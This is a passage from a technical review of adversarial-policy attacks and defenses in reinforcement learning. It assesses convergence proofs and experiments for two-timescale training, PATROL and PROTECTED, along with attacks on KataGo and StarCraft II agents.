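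Rock-Paper-Scissors is a counterexample to the squared version. Near even play, exploitability and the envelope's slope are both proportional to the victim's distance from even play. Halving that distance halves the exploitability but divides the squared slope by four, so the exploitability exceeds any fixed multiple of the squared slope when the victim is close enough to even play. A better proof might still recover the faster rate, which holds in Rock-Paper-Scissors because the worst-case value there is concave. This proof supports only δ⁻⁴, with a victim step size proportional to δ² rather than δ.

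For Algorithm 2, Liu and colleagues say only that T is polynomial. The theorem they rely on gives about δ⁻¹⁰.

| Method | Victim's step size | Attacker's step size | Rounds needed | Rounds at δ = 0.1, constants aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 | δ² | Best response | δ⁻⁴ | 10 thousand |
| Algorithm 2 | δ⁸ | δ⁴ | δ⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion |
| Two timescales with sampled gradients (Daskalakis and colleagues) | δ^10.5 | δ⁶ | δ^−12.5 | 3 trillion |

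All three rates are polynomial, so the claim of provable efficiency holds in the technical sense. But in the sampled version, the number of rounds also grows with the 17.5th power of the mismatch coefficient and the 48.5th power of 1/(1 − γ), and at γ = 0.99 the last factor alone is 10⁹⁷. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimize these exponents and say they can almost certainly be improved. As it stands, the theorem supports choosing a faster attacker but does not help predict how long training will take.

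### What the proof assumes

The theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions, and policies that store a separate probability for each action in each state. A neural network shares its weights across states, so a change that helps in one state can hurt in another, and the proof of gradient domination no longer applies. The proof also assumes exact gradients. Liu and colleagues say sampled gradients would work too, and the earlier theorem supports this, though with the drawback shown in the table.

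Both players must observe the full state, which excludes games with hidden information, such as poker. Redefining the state can remove this obstacle, but it can also make the game exponentially larger. The trainer also needs the benign policy, because both algorithms use it in every round. If the operator later updates agent α's normal behavior, the guarantee for a budget below 1 no longer applies.

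The mismatch coefficient must be finite, and this condition is easy to violate. The coefficient compares how often play visits a state when one player best-responds to the other's policy with the probability that a game starts in that state. It is the largest such ratio over all states and policies. If best-response play spends 20% of its discounted time in a state where 1% of games begin, the ratio is 20. If no game begins there, the ratio is infinite and the theorem's guarantee does not apply. Many games start from one fixed position, which makes the ratio infinite for almost every later state.

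Liu and colleagues correctly say that the condition is weaker than some alternatives, which require a finite ratio for every pair of policies. Daskalakis and colleagues show the difference with a five-state game. Play never starts in one of the states, but the coefficient remains finite because only a player acting against its own interest would lead play there. The weaker condition helps with states that sensible players avoid, but not with states that arise in the ordinary middle of a match.

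A trainer with a simulator can get around this by starting training games in randomly chosen states. If all states are equally likely, the coefficient is at most the number of states. The guarantee then applies to the average over all starting states. The excess exploitability from the real starting state could be as large as δ times the number of states, so training would have to aim for a correspondingly smaller δ.

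### Guarantees for the final policy

Daskalakis and colleagues left open the problem of finding gradient methods of this kind whose last policy converges. Liu and colleagues say that their theorem extends to the last policy with regularization, typically a small term in the objective that discourages extreme probabilities. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, this term damps the swings, so the players spiral inward. In games where the equilibrium is not to play every action equally often, the term also shifts where the players settle, so it has to shrink over time or stay very small. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) cites the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues as evidence that learning in polynomial time does not require regularization, although that theorem concerns the average over the run.

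*Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games* (2025) uses regularization in a broader class of games, where payoffs can depend on the whole state distribution. The two players take gradient steps in turn, and the method outputs the best policy pair of the run. The guarantee covers the last pair only for a subclass of these games, and only in expectation.

*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang 2026) gives a stronger result for ordinary zero-sum Markov games. The players learn from a single continuous run of play and see only the states, their own actions and their own rewards. With high probability, the current policies are within about t^(−1/4) of equilibrium at every step t, so reaching accuracy δ takes about δ⁻⁴ samples. Earlier methods with guarantees for the last policy needed δ⁻⁸ or more. The result also applies to partial control, because the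 modified game is itself an ordinary zero-sum Markov game.

Zhang replaces the requirement of a finite mismatch coefficient with the assumption that play gets from any state to any other within a bounded expected time, whatever policies the players use. The game can then start from a single fixed position. But the assumption fails in the many games where players can avoid some state forever.

The method in *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li 2026) avoids both conditions. Each iteration computes the value of the current pair of policies, then updates both players at once by solving a small regularized matrix game in every state. Without the regularization, which shrinks from one iteration to the next, the method can cycle. The current pair comes within δ of equilibrium after a number of iterations proportional to log(1/δ)/(1 − γ)², so each extra digit of accuracy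 takes only a fixed number of further iterations. The method doesn't need to compute a best response. But each iteration takes much more work than a gradient step and requires exact knowledge of the game's rewards and transition probabilities, so the method suits small games better than simulated robots.

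## How robust the trained victims were

Liu and colleagues tested their training method on Kuhn Poker, a three-card game, and Robosumo, a wrestling game. Kuhn Poker is small enough that a computer can find the strongest possible attacker exactly. In Robosumo, the researchers had to train attackers and see how well those attackers did.

### Kuhn Poker

Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. They can then bet one more chip, call a bet or fold. The researchers could find the attacker's best response by searching every possible sequence of play, so they used this search as the min oracle in Algorithm 1. They compared Algorithm 1 with Algorithm 2, where the attacker learns faster than the victim instead of using the search, and with single-timescale training, where both learn at the same speed.

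The victims were neural networks with one hidden layer of 128 units. The researchers repeated the experiment with two ways of computing the gradient step, advantage actor-critic and regret policy gradient. The first makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the agent expected. The second reduces the amount by which other actions would have done better. Over five random seeds, training with the min oracle converged fastest, reached the lowest exploitability and varied least between runs. Algorithm 2 performed nearly as well when the attacker's learning rate was high enough relative to the victim's, and single-timescale training did worse.

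This supports the idea behind the method, that the victim should learn against an attacker that is always close to a best response. The theorem covers neither hidden cards nor neural networks, so this does not test it directly, and the method worked somewhat beyond the range of its proof.

### Robosumo

No search can cover the continuous joint movements of a Robosumo robot, so both players learned with PPO. Each victim trained for 30 million time steps. The researchers then froze it and trained a new attacker against it for 20 million steps, with an attack budget of 0.3, 0.7 or 1. These attackers had two-thirds as much training as their victims, compared with under 3% for the attackers that Gleave and colleagues trained.

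The comparison included single-timescale training, self-play and fictitious play, in which each player learns to beat the average of its opponent's past policies. Attackers did worst against victims trained with the two-timescale method at all three budgets.

The comparison with single-timescale training is the fairest of these. Self-play and fictitious play, in their usual form, don't use the benign policy or the attack budget, and they prepare the victim for an unconstrained opponent. At budgets of 0.3 and 0.7, some of the defense's advantage over them may come from knowing how agent α normally behaves rather than from the difference in learning speeds.

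Liu and colleagues also plotted the victim's score during training. It swung widely with one timescale and settled quickly with two. The plot shows a single seed because averaging several runs would smooth out the swings. That is reasonable for illustrating the problem, but one run isn't enough to tell how often it occurs. A steady score is also weak evidence of robustness, and the fresh attackers are a much better test, because the score only reflects play against the current attacker. It would look just as steady if that attacker had stopped finding weaknesses.

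### When the developer guesses the wrong budget

A developer rarely knows how much control an attacker will have, so Liu and colleagues trained victims for three defense budgets and attacked each victim with all three attack budgets. The table gives the attacker score, the attacker's win rate plus half its tie rate.

| Victim | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
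| No defense | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Trained for 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Trained for 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Trained for 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Every defended victim did better than the undefended one, even when the attacker's budget differed from the one the victim had trained against. In each column, the attacker scored lowest when the two budgets matched, as expected if training finds the most robust policy for each budget. But some of the gaps are small, and the paper gives no error bars. Telling 0.43 from 0.45 would take roughly 5,000 matches per entry, even ignoring differences between training runs.

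The victim did at most 0.06 worse when it overestimated the budget, and up to 0.21 worse when it underestimated it. The worst case was a victim trained for a budget of 0.3, which conceded 0.71 to an attacker with full control.

Rock-Paper-Scissors shows where this weakness comes from. Suppose the benign opponent always plays rock, a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. The most robust victim depends on ε:

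- **Below 1/3**, it always plays paper. It beats the benign policy's rock and loses when the attacker plays scissors, so its value is (1 − ε) − ε, or 1 − 2ε.
- **Between 1/3 and 2/3**, it plays paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. It earns 2/3 on average against rock and loses 1/3 against either paper or scissors, so its value is 2/3 − ε.
- **Above 2/3**, it plays all three equally and has a value of 0.

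The always-paper victim is the best choice at ε = 0.3, where its value is 0.4. Against full control it loses every game and has a value of −1. In attacker scores, the mismatches look like this:

| Victim | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.5 | Attack budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for 0.3: always paper | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Best for 0.5: paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Best for 1.0: even play | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

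A victim trained for a small attack budget learns to exploit patterns in the benign policy's behavior, which leaves it vulnerable to an attacker that behaves differently. The Robosumo victims probably did something similar.

The example also suggests that overestimating the budget may not always do so little harm. At ε = 0.3, playing the three moves equally often concedes 0.50, while always playing paper would concede only 0.30. The harm depends on how much the victim can gain by exploiting the benign policy's habits. A player who always chooses rock is very easy to exploit, and a trained wrestler is presumably much less so.

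### What a trained attacker cannot show

Testing a victim against one attacker gives only a lower bound on its exploitability, because a stronger attacker might exist. In Kuhn Poker the search rules out a stronger attacker, but in Robosumo how tight the bound is depends on how well PPO finds weaknesses.

The score of 0.50 at full control may overstate the victim's robustness. Liu and colleagues do not say which type of robot the budget table describes, but both wrestlers in a match are of the same type, so the game is symmetric. An attacker with full control can therefore secure at least 0.5 against any victim by playing an equilibrium policy. A measured 0.50 means that either the victim was essentially perfect or the attackers missed a weakness. The second seems more likely after only 30 million steps of training.

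Averaging may also hide weaknesses in the victims. In You Shall Not Pass, the best attacker won far more often than the average one. If the Robosumo scores are averages over several attackers, the best attacker may have done considerably better than the average in the table.

The theorem does not cover neural networks in continuous control, so the only evidence that these victims are robust comes from tests against the attackers the researchers tried.

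### PATROL and its guarantee

PATROL, which Guo and colleagues also present as the first provable defense, trains several policies for each player, two in most of their experiments. In each round, it uses PPO to improve each policy against its strongest available opponent. The goal is a Nash equilibrium under full control, so the method needs neither an attack budget nor a benign policy.

They prove that the final policies form an approximate equilibrium, with an error that shrinks as training uses more episodes to estimate the value function. Unlike Liu and colleagues' theorem, theirs allows continuous actions. But it requires a smooth value function, does not apply to turn-based games such as Go and poker, and gives no bound on training time.

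The proof also appears to have a gap. Guo and colleagues derive an inequality for the change in value between consecutive updates, then apply it to the much larger distance between the current policy and the equilibrium. This step would be valid if the value were concave in one player's policy and convex in the other's, but they want the theorem to cover functions without this property. Such a function can be smooth and still have two peaks, so small uphill steps may end on the lower one.

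In one of Guo and colleagues' own test games, the equilibrium they report PATROL finding is stable only against small changes. The first player chooses x to minimize x³ − 9x² − 2x³y², and the second chooses y to maximize it, with both numbers between −50 and 50. Guo and colleagues list the equilibrium as x = 6, y = 0, where the function is −108. If y stays at 0, however, the first player can lower the function to −147,500 by moving to x = −50. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in finite Markov games because gradient domination rules out poor local optima.

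Neither theorem guarantees a good worst case. When Guo and colleagues' two trained players played each other in You Shall Not Pass, one side won only 24% of games.

PATROL's experimental results are stronger than its proof. Across six complex games, attackers generally won less often against victims trained with PATROL than against victims trained with three versions of self-play, although there was no clear difference in the sumo game between Ant robots. Liu and colleagues also compared each new attacker with the opponent the victim had trained against, and the new attackers did worse on average. This is a useful check because near an equilibrium, no new attacker should do much better than the existing opponent. They do not report this comparison for Robosumo.

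### The cost of preparing for the worst

The budget table has no column for an attack budget of 0, so it does not show how the defended victims perform when nobody attacks. In the Rock-Paper-Scissors example, the defense greatly lowers performance when there is no attack. Playing the three moves equally often only breaks even against an opponent who always chooses rock, while paper would win every game.

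*Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng et al. 2024), a paper by an overlapping team at the same conference, raises this objection to worst-case training in general. It points out that real attackers may have to get past protected sensors and often fail to find the optimal attack. A victim trained only for the worst case may therefore earn less reward in ordinary use.

Their remedy, called PROTECTED, is to keep several policies and choose between them after deployment. Training builds the set one policy at a time, looking for a new policy that does much better than the existing ones against some attacker. At the start of each episode, the victim draws a policy at random, and afterwards it gives more weight to policies that have earned high rewards. With K policies, T episodes and H steps per episode, each worth at most 1, the average shortfall from the best policy in the set is at most

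$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{T}}$$

For five policies and 800 episodes, this is about 20% of the maximum reward. In the experiments, the victim reliably identified the best policy within 800 episodes.

The researchers compared five-policy sets with three earlier methods of worst-case training on four simulated robots. On the walking robot Walker2d, the five-policy set had an average reward of 6,319 without an attack, compared with 4,178 for the best earlier method. Under the strongest attack, it had 5,803, compared with 2,722. On the Ant robot, the gain was 3% without an attack, well within the variation between episodes, but 36% under the strongest attack.

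These results favor PROTECTED but are only indirect evidence for the objection. If the earlier victims had been the most robust possible, no remedy could have improved on them against an optimal attacker. Some of the gain probably comes from better training overall rather than from removing a trade-off. Training also took about twice as long. The attackers in this study altered what the robot observed, so the numbers do not apply to attacks through another agent.

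The idea could still apply there. A Rock-Paper-Scissors player could keep two strategies, always playing paper and playing all three moves equally often, and shift toward the second when paper starts to lose. But an attacker could behave normally until the victim relied on paper, then switch to scissors and win several games before the victim adjusted.

### Defended victims in other games

Go is a harder test of adversarial training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied three defenses for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. An earlier attack had beaten KataGo by getting it to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups and then capturing the ring. Human amateurs can easily learn to avoid losing this way.

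KataGo's developer had added examples of the attack to the program's training. The defended program never lost to the original attacker, but the attacker won 92% of games after further training that used 8% as much computation as the defense. A different attacker won 91% with a new trick that did not involve rings, even though KataGo searched enough positions per move to play at a superhuman level. Tseng and colleagues also gave KataGo a different type of neural network, and ring attacks still beat it.

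In the remaining defense, victim and attacker trained alternately for nine rounds. The final victim still beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, so training had not cycled through strategies as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. But it lost to new variants of the ring attack that a human can barely tell from the earlier ones. Its network had learned to stop particular versions of the attack, not the ring attack in general.

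This matters for Liu and colleagues' method because timescale separation addresses cycling in training but may do little for a network that generalizes badly. The Go results do not refute the method, since Tseng and colleagues trained each side at length against a frozen opponent instead of updating the victim in small steps. They do suggest a tougher test for Robosumo, which would be to start new attackers from policies that had already beaten other victims, as was done for most of the successful Go attackers.

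The defense is also weaker when the attack comes from an agent it did not anticipate. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that take no part in the victim's task. In a StarCraft II duel between two soldiers, adding hostile bystanders cut an undefended victim's win rate from 100% to 4%. A victim trained with PATROL won 82% of duels under attack, but its win rate fell to 38% when the researchers changed the number of attackers and retrained them.

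PATROL's guarantee does not cover extra agents, because adding them creates a different game. The same would be true for a victim trained by Liu and colleagues' method. They note that one attacker could control several agents through a joint policy, but the trainer would have to include those agents from the start.

Peng and colleagues also found that simple retraining made victims much weaker when they were not under attack. In a StarCraft II team battle, retraining against three fixed attackers raised the victims' win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. The retraining had not converged, so a longer or better run might have reduced that loss. Even so, this result supports the objection to defensive training more directly than the results for PROTECTED do, because the attack came through other agents' behavior.

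Liu et al. have published their code, so others can rerun the Robosumo experiments. Two later attack papers did not test the defense. Peng et al. tested PATROL but not two-timescale training. Jiang et al. cite Liu et al. only for their approach to stealth, and compare their own attack with the older methods of Gleave et al. and Guo et al.
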